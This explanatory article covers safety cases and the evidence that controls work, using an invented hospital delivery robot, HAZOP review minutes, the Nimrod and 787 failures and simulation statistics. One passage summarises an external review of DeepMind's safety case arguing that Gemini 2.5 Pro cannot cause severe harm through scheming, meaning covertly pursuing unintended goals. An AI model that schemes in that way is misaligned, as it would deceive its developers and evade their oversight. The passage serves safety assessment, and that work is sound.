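# Evidence that safety controls work and are practicable: review minutes, simulation results, in-service feedback and feasibility reviews

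## Safety cases, controls and what has to be shown

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run railways, build aircraft or supply the armed forces write safety cases for a regulator, or for whoever has to accept the risk, and developers of systems that contain artificial intelligence (AI) now write them too. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) traces the practice to accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. The operators had not ignored safety, and standards existed, but they had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically. Until then, operators could mostly claim to be safe by following the regulator's codes, whereas a safety case regime requires them to argue that their own systems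 are acceptably safe.

No system is absolutely safe, so the argument aims to show that risk is within an agreed tolerable level. It also has to specify the setting, because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong place. Kelly illustrates this with the difficulty of arguing that a house brick is safe. The definition of a safety case has hardly changed since. The phrase "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" still appears in the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), and in the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026).

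### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a true-or-false statement that needs support. Evidence is the factual material that supports it, such as a test report, a set of records or the minutes of a meeting. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Kelly calls argument without evidence "unfounded" and evidence without argument "unexplained". In Kelly's experience, the argument is the part that people leave out. Safety cases contain hundreds of pages of failure analysis but little explanation of how it bears on safety, so the reader has to guess.

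Suppose a hospital runs 50 robots that deliver medicines and linen along its corridors. (The example and all its figures are invented.) Each robot steers using a learned person detector, a neural network trained on camera images to find people. The hazard, meaning a state of the system that could lead to harm, is a robot driving towards a person the detector has missed. To manage that hazard, the developers add a separate laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever is nearest and stops the robot when anything comes too close, regardless of the person detector's output.

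The writer of the safety case breaks each broad claim into narrower ones until evidence could confirm or refute each of them. For example, "The robots are acceptably safe in the hospital's corridors" is too vague for any single test to support. A narrower claim is "The robot stops before it touches a person who steps out of a doorway at walking pace", which the developers can test by measurement.

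Each step down in a safety case needs its own justification. If the developers ran their stopping tests on a dry floor, somebody has to justify treating those tests as good evidence about a freshly mopped corridor. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of safety case templates at the consultancy Adelard for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, call such a justification a side claim, and they call a claim asserted without any justification an assumption. They also separate what a report purports to show from whether anyone should trust it, and admit that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive". Their templates leave room for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim or its support.

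### What a control is

A control is a measure that removes a cause of a hazard, or that detects and manages the cause by design or in operation. Bloomfield and colleagues regard removal as the ideal. Medical device makers follow a similar order of preference under the international standard ISO 14971. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that they should make the design inherently safe if possible, add protective measures if not, and give users safety information where protection leaves too much risk. Sending the robots only through service tunnels that people never enter would remove the cause. The laser scanner is a protective measure, and a sign that warns visitors about robots is safety information, which is the weakest of the three types of control.

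Three kinds of control come up often in systems that contain AI.

The laser scanner is a simple monitor that can overrule a learned component. Nobody can yet give strong assurance for a learned detector, so engineers place a simpler device beside it and rely mostly on that. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish guards that monitor the environment (such as whether it is too dark for the camera), the learned component's internal state, and whether the component's behaviour stays within set bounds. When a guard trips, the system takes a recovery action, such as slowing down or stopping. In their example, the guards use no machine learning, so that engineers can assure them with conventional methods.

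A monitor helps only if it fails at different times from the component it watches. If two cameras each miss 15% of vehicles and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same vehicle about 2% of the time (0.15 × 0.15), but fog can blind both at once and make this happen more often. A monitor also shouldn't be too sensitive, because a scanner that trips at every passing trolley will leave robots standing in corridors where staff need to push beds.

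One kind of control limits where the system may operate. For example, the Adelard templates include the claim that a vehicle drives itself only within the city of Vitoria. That limit relies on satellite positioning and up-to-date maps. The safety argument also has to cover what happens outside the limit. Hawkins and colleagues split the whole argument into one claim for operation inside the defined conditions and another for operation outside them, including unplanned excursions. For example, a hospital that bars its robots from the children's ward still has to say what a robot does if a lift opens on the wrong floor.

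**A human check** means that a person reviews the machine's decision before it takes effect, or watches and can step in. Adelard held workshops with outside experts to look for weaknesses in its templates, and one weakness it recorded was that the machine's decision can skew the reviewer's own. If a porter at a remote screen confirms that a corridor is clear when the screen already displays "clear", the porter's agreement may add very little. The suggested remedies are robust training, clearer displays and additional checks.

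### Four separate claims

"We fitted laser scanners to deal with collisions" sounds like one assurance. A safety case has to pull at least four claims out of it:

- The developers identified all the potential controls, including ones they went on to reject.
- They implemented the scanner: all 50 robots carry it, connected and set as the design requires.
- The scanner is effective, so fewer people come to harm than would without it.
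- The scanner is practicable, and any further control that they turned down is not.

Any of these can be true while another is false. The hospital might fit a scanner to every robot exactly as specified, but the specified height might let the beam pass under a patient's outstretched leg. Or the scanner might work well, but nobody considered the simpler option of halving the robots' speed.

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify separately that a control has been implemented and that it is effective. BSI suggests that the implementation check can form part of design verification and the effectiveness check part of design validation. Van Vroonhoven, convener of the working group behind the standard, adds in the white paper *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that the manufacturer's risk plan must schedule both activities. The standard also requires manufacturers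 to check that a control has not created new risks or altered others.

Effectiveness is the share of harm that a control prevents, compared with the same system in the same conditions without it:

effectiveness = 1 − (harm rate with the control ÷ harm rate without it)

Both rates count harm over the same unit of exposure, or amount of use, such as hours, miles, or encounters with people. Suppose the robots would injure eight people per million operating hours without the scanner and two with it. Effectiveness is then 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. A value of zero means the control does nothing. A negative value means it causes more harm than it prevents, as a scanner might if its sudden stops made people trip.

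The ratio isolates a control's effect only if it compares the same system in the same conditions. If the hospital installs the scanners and lowers the speed limit in the same week, a fall in injuries reflects both changes. The ratio also doesn't measure how much harm remains. A control that removes 90% of a frequent harm can leave more harm than one that removes half of a rare one.

People often compute the same ratio on something other than harm. The Adelard templates include an illustrative claim that adding a satellite positioning guard cuts false traffic light detections by 80%. Such a result could be useful, but the safety case would need a further claim connecting false detections to injuries.

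A control is practicable if it is technically possible and the risk it removes justifies its cost, delay and loss of function. In Britain, practicability is part of a legal test called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a risk must be reduced until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from the national workplace safety regulator, sets a presumption in favour of adopting the measure and warns that a risk that is ALARP can still hurt someone.

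### Where the four kinds of evidence come from

The short list of evidence in the Adelard templates has a narrower purpose than setting out how to show that controls work and are practicable, though readers can easily mistake it for that.

The list stands in section 6.4.3, inside the template for hazard analysis. That template has six claims. Three are about what goes into the analysis: adequate criteria for judging risk, an appropriate process, and suitably qualified and experienced people, whom British engineers call SQEP. The other three are about what comes out, namely that the analysis has identified all relevant scenarios, all credible causes and all potential controls. Section 6.4.3 deals with the last of these, which carries the label CH1.6, and suggests four types of evidence for it:

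- minutes from review meetings
- simulation results from the hazard analysis that demonstrate effectiveness
- feedback from performance in service
- lists of potential controls, with a review of their feasibility and practicality

Bloomfield and colleagues offered the four kinds of evidence to support the claim that the analysis had found every control worth considering. They discuss whether a given control is practicable in section 5.3.3 for a machine learning component and in section 5.2.4 for the whole system. The main evidence they suggest in those sections is a trade-off analysis that weighs the improvement from each control against its cost.

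Two remarks in section 6.4.3 explain why simulations of effectiveness appear under a claim about completeness. The first is that a control may turn out to be ineffective. The developers then have to remove or replace it, which means the list they thought was complete was not. The second is that noting each control's likely effectiveness and feasibility while listing it makes the ALARP argument simpler later. A team that writes "scanner: would stop most collisions, needs a new mounting bracket" next to the entry has started that argument but not finished it.

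The four kinds of evidence can therefore help support claims that a control is effective and practicable, but each time someone has to argue how the evidence supports the claim. For example, minutes that record a discussion of the scanner are evidence that the team considered it, but not that it works, unless the team had test results at the meeting.

The hazard log, which many engineers would consult first, is the maintained record of hazards, their causes, the chosen controls and the evidence for each. In the Adelard scheme, the only controls it ends up listing are those the developers implemented. To find out whether they also considered lower speeds or service tunnels, a reader will have to look in the minutes and the list of candidate controls.

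### Why AI makes all four claims harder

The basic check on a list of controls is whether somebody has considered what could control each identified cause of a hazard. In conventional software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out and ask what happens if those lines are wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that for a learned component, the engineer can trace it only as far as the training data, the learning parameters and the test cases. The developers can show that the person detector found a wheelchair user in a particular test image, but they cannot show from this that it will find wheelchair users in general, or say which part of the network would be at fault if it did not. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a modern AI system can do after they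 have trained it, whereas older safety cases could start from a specification. The list cannot include causes that nobody has discovered yet, or the controls for them.

The list may also lose controls that nobody had to add before. A porter pushing a trolley sees the wet floor, hears someone shout and stops. Removing the porter also removes every control that relied on an alert person nearby. Remote monitoring can replace some of these controls, but Bloomfield and colleagues expect it to need trained staff and doubt that it will be effective in every situation.

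When software changes often, somebody has to keep renewing the claim that the controls are implemented. A hospital that rolls out an update in stages will run two versions of the robot in the same corridors for a while. Some monitors rely on a confidence score that the learned component itself produces, and the threshold at which they act has to be recalibrated whenever the model changes. Lee and colleagues add that an outside AI supplier can change the model without telling the organisation that owns the safety case. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes older practice as relying on a stable system, stable evidence and a change process that people manage, and argues that autonomous systems built on AI unsettle all three. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes one response, a continuous assurance case, in which evidence from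 deployment can strengthen, challenge or invalidate the developers' earlier claims.

Showing that a control is effective requires two harm rates, one with the control and one without it, and with a learned component even the rate of dangerous failures is hard to state. Developers usually report figures such as recall, the share of real objects that a detector finds in a test set. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an object detector called YOLOv3 with a recall of 0.87 on traffic lights. That figure cannot be converted into an accident rate, because recall over single images does not distinguish brief misses from sustained ones. A vehicle that misses a light in one video frame may well find it in the next, while missing it for several seconds could kill someone. Monitoring during operation does not by itself provide the failure rate either. *CUBICS* (2026) observes that runtime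 monitors typically report whether the system violated a constraint, without a quantified probability of failure. Software changes can also invalidate the comparison of harm rates. If the developers retrain the person detector between measuring injuries without the scanner and measuring them with it, the two measurements describe different systems.

Controls for machine learning can be so expensive, slow or technically difficult to build that a developer may be able to use only a few of those on the list. Some also conflict with each other. An ensemble, in which several models process the same input and the system combines their outputs, may improve detection but cost too much to verify or respond too slowly for a moving robot. Cost and time also limit testing. For both reasons, Bloomfield and colleagues consider it impracticable to drive millions of real-world miles purely to reduce uncertainty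 about the risk. They suggest adding a monitor, giving operators more control where that is still safe, or deploying in a limited capacity and gaining confidence from there when developers cannot identify any practicable design control for the learned component. If developers still cannot show that the risk is tolerable and ALARP, they should consider not deploying the system.

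## Minutes of safety reviews

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest review minutes as evidence for the lists of scenarios and causes in a hazard analysis, and for the list of controls. Minutes are no stronger as evidence than the meeting they record, so a reader needs to know how such a meeting runs.

### How a HAZOP session runs

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design one part at a time and asks how each could depart from what the designer intended. In *HAZOP failure*, Feltoe (2013) calls it probably the most widely used technique for identifying hazards in the process industry. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) set out the procedure for chemical plants and allow a modified form for electronic control systems and materials handling. The hospital robots would need the modified form.

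The developers first supply the material for the review. For a chemical plant, this is mainly a diagram of the pipes and instruments. For the robots, it would be the operating conditions, the existing controls, any incident reports, a description of each function, and a diagram of the sensors, brakes and software. The developers also need to summarize the person detector's training data and test results. All of this material must describe the current version of the robot, or the team will review an outdated one.

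About five to eight people attend, including engineers, managers and operating staff. The chair should have experience of HAZOP and be independent of the operator. In New South Wales, if planning consent requires a company to hold a HAZOP, the planning authority typically has to approve the chair. For the robots, the team might include a porter, a nurse, the engineer who designed the brakes and the engineer who trained the person detector. Bloomfield and colleagues want specialists in the type of machine learning in use, and evidence of each person's background, qualifications and training.

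The session then follows a fixed sequence:

1. The designer explains what one function should do, for example "stop for a person ahead".
2. The chair picks a guide word, such as "no", "more" or "late", and the team turns it into a deviation from that function.
3. The team looks for causes of the deviation and works out the consequences.
4. The team considers the existing safeguards and decides whether the likelihood and the consequences together call for action.
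5. If they do, the secretary minutes a problem and the chair names someone to deal with it.
6. The chair moves to the next guide word, then to the next function, and finally to the system as a whole.

With the guide word "no", the robot does not stop at all, perhaps because the scanner's beam passes under a patient's outstretched leg. With "more", it might brake so hard that its load slides off. For "late", the team could identify a wet floor or an overloaded processor as the cause of a delayed stop.

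The NSW Department of Planning tells teams to look for problems and not get stuck solving them, since a specialist can work on the solution later. This is sensible advice for running a meeting, but the minutes may then list many causes and very few candidate controls. A team that wants to claim it identified all potential controls will probably need a second session on the options for control.

After the session, each action owner investigates, reports back, and either proposes a change or explains why none is necessary. Someone then closes the action, updates the drawings, procedures and training material, and enters the result in the hazard log. Ideally, that person did not work on the action.

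Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, surveyed ten offshore operators for HSE in the 1990s. At a large majority, the operating side or the project engineer closed the actions, and only a small minority had a second party verify the closure. Some companies minuted only the items that led to an action, others also recorded hazards that the design already dealt with, and others made an entry for every guide word. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the results don't show how common each practice was. They concluded that incomplete records make it much harder to check a HAZOP's quality. If the minutes list only actions, a reader cannot tell whether the team considered a guide word such as "late" and found no problem, or never considered it. They also warned that full records do not guarantee a good study.

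### What a usable minute records

A minute that somebody can use as evidence two years later needs to contain:

- the exact version of the system and of the documents on the table
- who attended, what each person was competent to judge, and who was missing
- the options considered, including those that nobody liked
- the reason for each rejection
- any dissent, in the dissenter's own terms
- open actions, each with an owner and a date

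An entry for the hospital robots might look like this (as before, the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Session and version | Session 4, 12 March. Robot software 3.2, scanner settings 7, brake unit B |
| Present | Independent chair (has led 20 HAZOPs), brake engineer, machine learning engineer who trained the person detector, porter, ward nurse. Cleaning supervisor absent |
| Function and guide word | Stop for a person ahead: "late" |
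| Cause | Wet floor after mopping lengthens the stopping distance |
| Consequence | Robot hits a person who steps out of a doorway |
| Existing control | Laser scanner triggers the brakes at 1.5 metres. Stopping tests cover dry floors only |
| Options considered | (a) Halve the speed everywhere. (b) Halve the speed for an hour after scheduled mopping. (c) Trigger the brakes at 3 metres |
| Decision | Take (b) forward. Reject (a): porter estimates that medicine rounds would run 40 minutes late. Reject (c): robots would stop for distant trolleys and block the corridor |
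| Dissent | Nurse prefers (a), because cleaners mop up spills at any hour and a timetable will miss them |
| Open action | Brake engineer to measure stopping distance on a wet floor at full and half speed by 26 March. Decision on (b) is provisional until then |

### What minutes can prove

The entry is direct evidence that on 12 March five people considered late braking on a wet floor in software version 3.2, discussed three options and rejected two of them for stated reasons. It does not directly show that halving the speed will prevent collisions, and until the brake engineer has run the test, that claim relies on the judgement of the people at the meeting. The claim that option (a) is impracticable relies on one porter's estimate. The entry provides no evidence that anybody has implemented option (b).

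*SSA Evaluation Activities*, EUROCONTROL guidance for air traffic systems, distinguishes a review, which gives a qualitative assessment of correctness, from an analysis, which gives repeatable evidence. For example, a second engineer who tests the same robot on the same wet floor should measure about the same stopping distance, but a second team reviewing the same drawings might never think of wet floors. Minutes that cite the stopping test can help a reader find it, but the support for the claim comes from the test.

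Minutes are also weak evidence that a list is complete, because they don't show which questions people failed to ask. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that completeness is hard to demonstrate for any qualitative analysis, and instead ask developers to show that they used all reasonable means to achieve it.

### How well reviewers find hazards and judge risk

One way to measure a review is to compare its list of hazards with the problems that turn up afterwards. In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor studied the completeness of a risk analysis procedure in practice, while a company built and ran a chemical plant. This comparison can miss rare hazards, which may not turn up for decades. Rushton and colleagues argue that even fifteen years of satisfactory operation would not rule out serious design faults.

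Accidents provide another measure. Barton and Rae (2012) suggested that in about 20% of accidents, a safety activity had failed to identify a hazard that it could reasonably have been expected to find. The share of hazards that reviews miss can be different. Suppose a team finds 95 of 100 hazards. If those 95 lead to eight accidents despite their controls, and the five missed hazards lead to two, then missed hazards account for 20% of accidents but only 5% of hazards. Neither measure gives the hospital a detection rate for its own HAZOP.

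More research exists on how well experts estimate risk once they have identified a hazard. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed evidence from psychology, economics and forecasting and concluded that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight only where the expert understands a local causal mechanism well. Experts do best when a few physical laws from one field determine the outcome, and they need feedback on their past judgements to improve. The brake engineer's guess about stopping distance meets both conditions, while a guess about how often the person detector will miss a crouching child over the next five years meets neither. Experts who go beyond their data are often no more accurate than lay people, but they are more confident. In one experiment, insurance underwriters, who worked with mortality risks every day, judged those risks only slightly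 better than lay subjects did.

Combining several estimates helps if people write them down before they talk. Suppose two reviewers guess that a wet floor adds 20 cm and 60 cm to the stopping distance, and the true figure is 50 cm. Their errors are 30 cm and 10 cm, which average 20 cm, but the average of their guesses is 40 cm, which is wrong by only 10 cm. Averaging helps here because the guesses fall on both sides of the true figure. If the guesses are 20 cm and 30 cm, their average is wrong by 25 cm, the same as the reviewers' average error. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that complicated ways of processing expert opinions beat simple ones such as averaging.

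Agreement among reviewers is a poor guide to accuracy. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) used expert forecasts that could later be checked against the true answers, and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Words can also hide disagreement, because people mean very different things by phrases such as "medium likelihood". Minutes that record each reviewer's estimate as a numerical range are therefore more useful than minutes that record only that "the team agreed that the risk was medium".

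### When a review gives false confidence

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, studied safety activities that give people more confidence than the findings justify. They call this probative blindness. The people involved hold the meeting or run the test rather than skip it, and believe that it would have revealed a problem.

One of their four case studies follows a hazard that was raised in a meeting and later dropped from the record. In February 2009 the Australian government announced a programme to subsidise home insulation. Two weeks later, representatives of the installation industry told officials about deaths in New Zealand involving reflective foil. Nobody from the electrical trades was at the meeting, and the officials did not seek more information about the deaths afterwards. Risk workshops followed in March, but the risk register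 they produced in April left out training, competence and workplace safety. Between October 2009 and February 2010 four people died on separate installation projects, two of them by electrocution involving metal staples and reflective foil.

Somebody who read only the register would have concluded that the officials had assessed the risks and that electrocution was not among them. Comparing the minutes of every meeting with the final register, line by line, would have revealed the omission. The hospital could check its hazard log in the same way with little effort.

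Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that lead to probative blindness:

- people already believe strongly that the system is safe
- they are aiming for compliance instead of safety
- success means not finding problems
- they badly want certainty and closure
- they lack the skills or staff for a proper investigation
- the safety work is separate from design and operation
- it would be hard to respond to any problem they found

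Rae and Alexander present these as tentative hypotheses. They worked backwards from well-documented disasters and did not compare them with projects that went well, so their study cannot show how common the phenomenon is.

Recording dissent in the minutes should help keep some doubts visible. In 2003, while the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit, engineers assessed the damage from foam that had struck its wing at launch. They had low confidence in their conclusion that the damage was acceptable, but the result was presented with less uncertainty as it was passed up to the mission managers. The shuttle broke up on re-entry. Minutes in the engineers' own words might have kept the doubt visible, although a manager could still have ignored it.

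The support for this remedy comes mostly from outside safety engineering. In their review of forecasting, Rae and Alexander report that groups tend to settle on the majority view when nobody can demonstrate the right answer, and that a minority does better when it can justify its position. They recommend making sure minority views are expressed and letting people revise their estimates after the discussion. These findings seem a reasonable basis for asking the nurse to write down an objection, but they don't measure how many accidents written objections prevent.

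### Nimrod and the limits of independence

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was that fuel overflowed from a valve, ran back along the fuselage and reached a hot air duct. The aircraft had a safety case, completed by 2005, that was meant to identify this sort of hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

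The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists the errors in the safety case. The safety case listed a fire detection and suppression system in the zone where the fire started, but that zone had none. It described the hot air duct as in use only while the engines started, but crews used it throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but the fleet had recorded about 30 such leaks a year as far back as 1988. The contractor's reports left more than 30% of the hazards unclassified and 40% of them open.

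Aircrew or maintainers could have corrected several of these errors within minutes, but operators at the Nimrod's base did not know that the original safety case existed. Everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed. Operating staff can catch such errors, which is why HAZOP guidance calls for them to attend and why the hospital's review needs its porter and the cleaning supervisor who was absent.

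Independent assessment is the usual remedy for a team's overconfidence in its own system. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016), written for independent safety assessors in Britain, lets the client comment on a report but not veto it or require changes. Assessors should put in more effort where the system could do more harm and where the safety case is more likely to contain errors. They should not base their level of effort on the risk claimed in the safety case, because the claimed risk may be tiny even in a badly flawed case. In its less strict guidance, EUROCONTROL considers separate evaluators necessary only for the most critical systems, and expects a mix of controllers, pilots and engineers to provide some objectivity by itself.

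Nimrod is awkward evidence for this remedy because its safety case also went through independent scrutiny, which failed. Reviews also failed for the Boeing 787's batteries. Rae and Alexander report that the battery maker documented a single test, in which engineers drove a nail through a cell, and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. The company that designed the battery subsystem used this conclusion in its risk analysis. Boeing reviewed that analysis, the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's, and neither found the problem. Boeing estimated that a cell would vent with smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Two serious battery incidents occurred within the fleet's first 52,000 flight hours.

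Four organisations had reviewed the batteries, but the later ones mostly reviewed the earlier ones' conclusions. An assessor from a different employer who starts from the developer's hazard list can miss whatever the developer missed. The assessor needs to go back to the test report or, better still, examine the battery itself.

### Reviewing AI systems

Independence is harder to obtain when few people are competent to review. Bloomfield and colleagues list "SQEP are hard to find" (SQEP are suitably qualified and experienced personnel) among the reasons to doubt a hazard analysis, and suggest training staff and expanding the team. A bigger team may help, but if its machine learning engineers have never worked on a safety case and its safety engineers have never trained a network, each group may defer to the other on the questions that matter most. The ISA Working Group asks assessors to state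 how they will fill gaps in their competence, for example by hiring technical specialists.

Reviewers of AI systems may also see only what the developer chooses to supply. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review done under this limit. Google DeepMind had published a safety case in which it argued that its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

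The reviewers praised the clarity of the argument and the company's decision to publish it. They then asked for things that any safety engineer would expect, and found many of them missing:

- **Purpose.** They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research.
- **Definition of harm.** The case did not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to adopt their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident.
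- **System and setting.** It was unclear whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google.
- **Hazard analysis.** DeepMind had not published the underlying work on hazards, risks and safety requirements, if it existed.
- **Period of validity.** The case needed to explain which observations would make it invalid, especially since developers actively try to improve some of the abilities that it said the model lacked.

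The reviewers also looked for counter-evidence. One step in DeepMind's argument was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers pointed to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone needing stealth. The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

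Requiring reviewers to look for counter-evidence directly counters strong prior belief. Barrett and colleagues deliberately set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they recommend that reviewers work individually before any discussion, to avoid group-think. The forecasting research gives this some support, since people who make a second estimate from different assumptions can improve on their first. The DeepMind review is a single case, and the reviewers themselves assessed how useful it had been. Bloomfield helped develop the method they applied. Nobody gave the same safety case to a second team to see whether it would find the same faults. The reviewers also held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended. Still, the CrowdStrike example is a fact anyone can check, and it damages the argument no matter who found it.

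The hospital equivalent would be to give one reviewer the job of arguing that the robots will hurt somebody, with access to the raw test recordings as well as the developer's summary. The minutes should record anything that reviewer asked to see but did not get.

### Language models as review aids

If competent reviewers are scarce, a language model might supply some of the questions. In *Automated HAZOP revisited*, Taylor dates the first automated HAZOP techniques to the 1970s and finds that they had still not replaced expensive manual studies. Unlike those techniques, language models can read a safety case as ordinary text and write objections to it.

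Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined 171 such objections, which Viger and colleagues had generated in 2024 from two real safety cases. One case was for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One objection was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect an intolerable loss of beam. Two safety experts scored each objection from 0 to 2 on three points: what the flaw was, where in the case it lay and why it mattered.

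The experts did not agree much. Rohlinger and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The results ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, and the lowest was for the reasons why the cruise control objections mattered. The experts gave the same score to 42 of these 75 objections (56%), when chance alone would have produced about 57%. The low value understates their agreement, because each expert gave the top score to about seven in ten objections, which raises the agreement expected by chance. They thought most of the reasons were good but disagreed about which ones weren't.

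Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring, using the objections on which both experts agreed. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 means that it reproduced the experts' labels perfectly. This score measures how well the program imitates the two experts' shared opinion, not whether the objections it rates highly point to real dangers.

Two 2025 studies they cite are also cautious. Odu and colleagues found that language models' output was "relatively good" but not sufficient to certify mission-critical systems without human intervention. Graydon observed that this line of work often counts hazards and failure conditions as defeaters, although they differ from flaws in an argument's logic. Graydon also doubted that generic searches for objections could replace safety analysis.

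Models have improved a great deal since Viger and colleagues generated the 171 objections, and a current model would probably write better ones. Better objections would not settle which ones deserve action, since the two experts disagreed about this after reading the same text. A hospital could reasonably use a model to produce extra questions before a HAZOP session, when a bad question takes up only a few minutes. The secretary should then record in the minutes which model the team used, what material it received, and why the team dismissed each objection it did not pursue.

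## Simulation results

Developers can simulate the same encounter thousands of times with and without the laser scanner, without injuring anyone, and count the collisions it prevents. Reviewers in a meeting can only give their opinion of that number. The count comes from a simulated hospital, so someone must also argue that the real hospital behaves the same way.

### From the hazard log to a number

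The developers first choose which encounters to simulate. They take ordinary ones from the operating conditions, such as a porter walking ahead of the robot or a bed coming the other way. From the hazard log they take the ones that worried the reviewers, such as someone stepping out of a doorway onto a wet floor. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) divided their tests of a self-driving golf cart in much the same way, taking the normal scenarios from the design specification and the failures, performance limits and misuse from the safety analysis.

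Developers of road vehicles can also base simulations on crashes. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024) describes two approaches. Researchers can simulate everyday traffic until virtual crashes happen, which requires accurate models of how people behave on the road, or vary the details of real crashes, which requires a lot of data on the seconds before impact. Written crash reports are easier to get than this data, but according to *The Case for Negative Data* (2025), it is unclear whether simulations built from them are realistic enough to support a safety claim.

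Each encounter then needs a weight that matches how often it happens in the real corridors, which the hospital might estimate from a few weeks of video. If the developers simulate 50 encounters at doorways and 50 in open corridors without weighting them, the result will treat the two kinds as equally common. Similarly, Gruber et al. (2019) found that the choice of accidents and the settings of the simulated system can both greatly change the predicted benefit of automatic braking for pedestrians.

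The developers now run every encounter twice, with the same starting positions and walking speeds, changing only whether the scanner can stop the robot. They then count the harm in each set. Counting hits alone would equate a gentle touch with a hard knock, so a better measure would weight each hit by the chance of injury at that speed and include any harm the scanner itself causes.

So far, the simulated scanner always works. Real scanners get dirty, lose power and send data late, so the developers also inject faults into the control. They blank out part of the beam, freeze a reading or delay the stop signal by half a second, then rerun the encounters. The most useful finding is probably what the robot does when the scanner stops sending data. If it stops, the medicine arrives late; if it carries on, the scanner's effectiveness is zero for as long as the fault lasts. An unnoticed fault lasting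 2% of operating time would reduce an effectiveness of 85% to about 83% (0.98 × 85%). Bloomfield and colleagues suggest choosing faults from known past incidents as one remedy for trials that miss critical situations.

For a simulation result to count in a safety case, the developers have to document how they produced it. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists what a reader needs, including the scenario database, the method for estimating how often each condition occurs, the sampling method, the models of sensors, vehicles and people, and evidence that each of these has been validated.

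### The robots' result and its interval

Suppose that in 10,000 simulated encounters the robots hit someone 200 times without the laser stop and 30 times with it. The stop's effectiveness is then 1 − 30/200, or 85%.

Another 10,000 encounters would give slightly different counts, so the developers should report an interval as well. The usual method works with the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two hit rates, which is 0.15 here. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that logarithm is:

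√(1/30 − 1/10,000 + 1/200 − 1/10,000) ≈ 0.195

To get a 95% interval, the developers multiply and divide the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.195), which is about 1.47. This gives a range of 0.10 to 0.22 for the ratio and about 78% to 90% for effectiveness. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of hits (30).

If the developers replay the same 10,000 encounters with and without the scanner, as they should, the two sets of runs are not independent. Suppose that all 30 hits with the scanner are also among the 200 without it. The scanner then prevented 170 of the 200 hits, and the interval for that share narrows a little, to between about 79% and 89%.

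### Running the dangerous cases more often

A good control makes its own effectiveness harder to measure, since it leaves few hits to count. The developers can buy precision with more runs, but most of the extra runs will be uneventful. Importance sampling is a cheaper way. The developers run the rare dangerous encounters far more often than they occur and then reduce the weight of each one to compensate:

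estimated hit rate = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, xᵢ is the encounter in run i, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the robot hits someone and 0 otherwise. p(xᵢ) is how often that encounter happens in the real corridors, and q(xᵢ) is how often the developers chose to simulate it.

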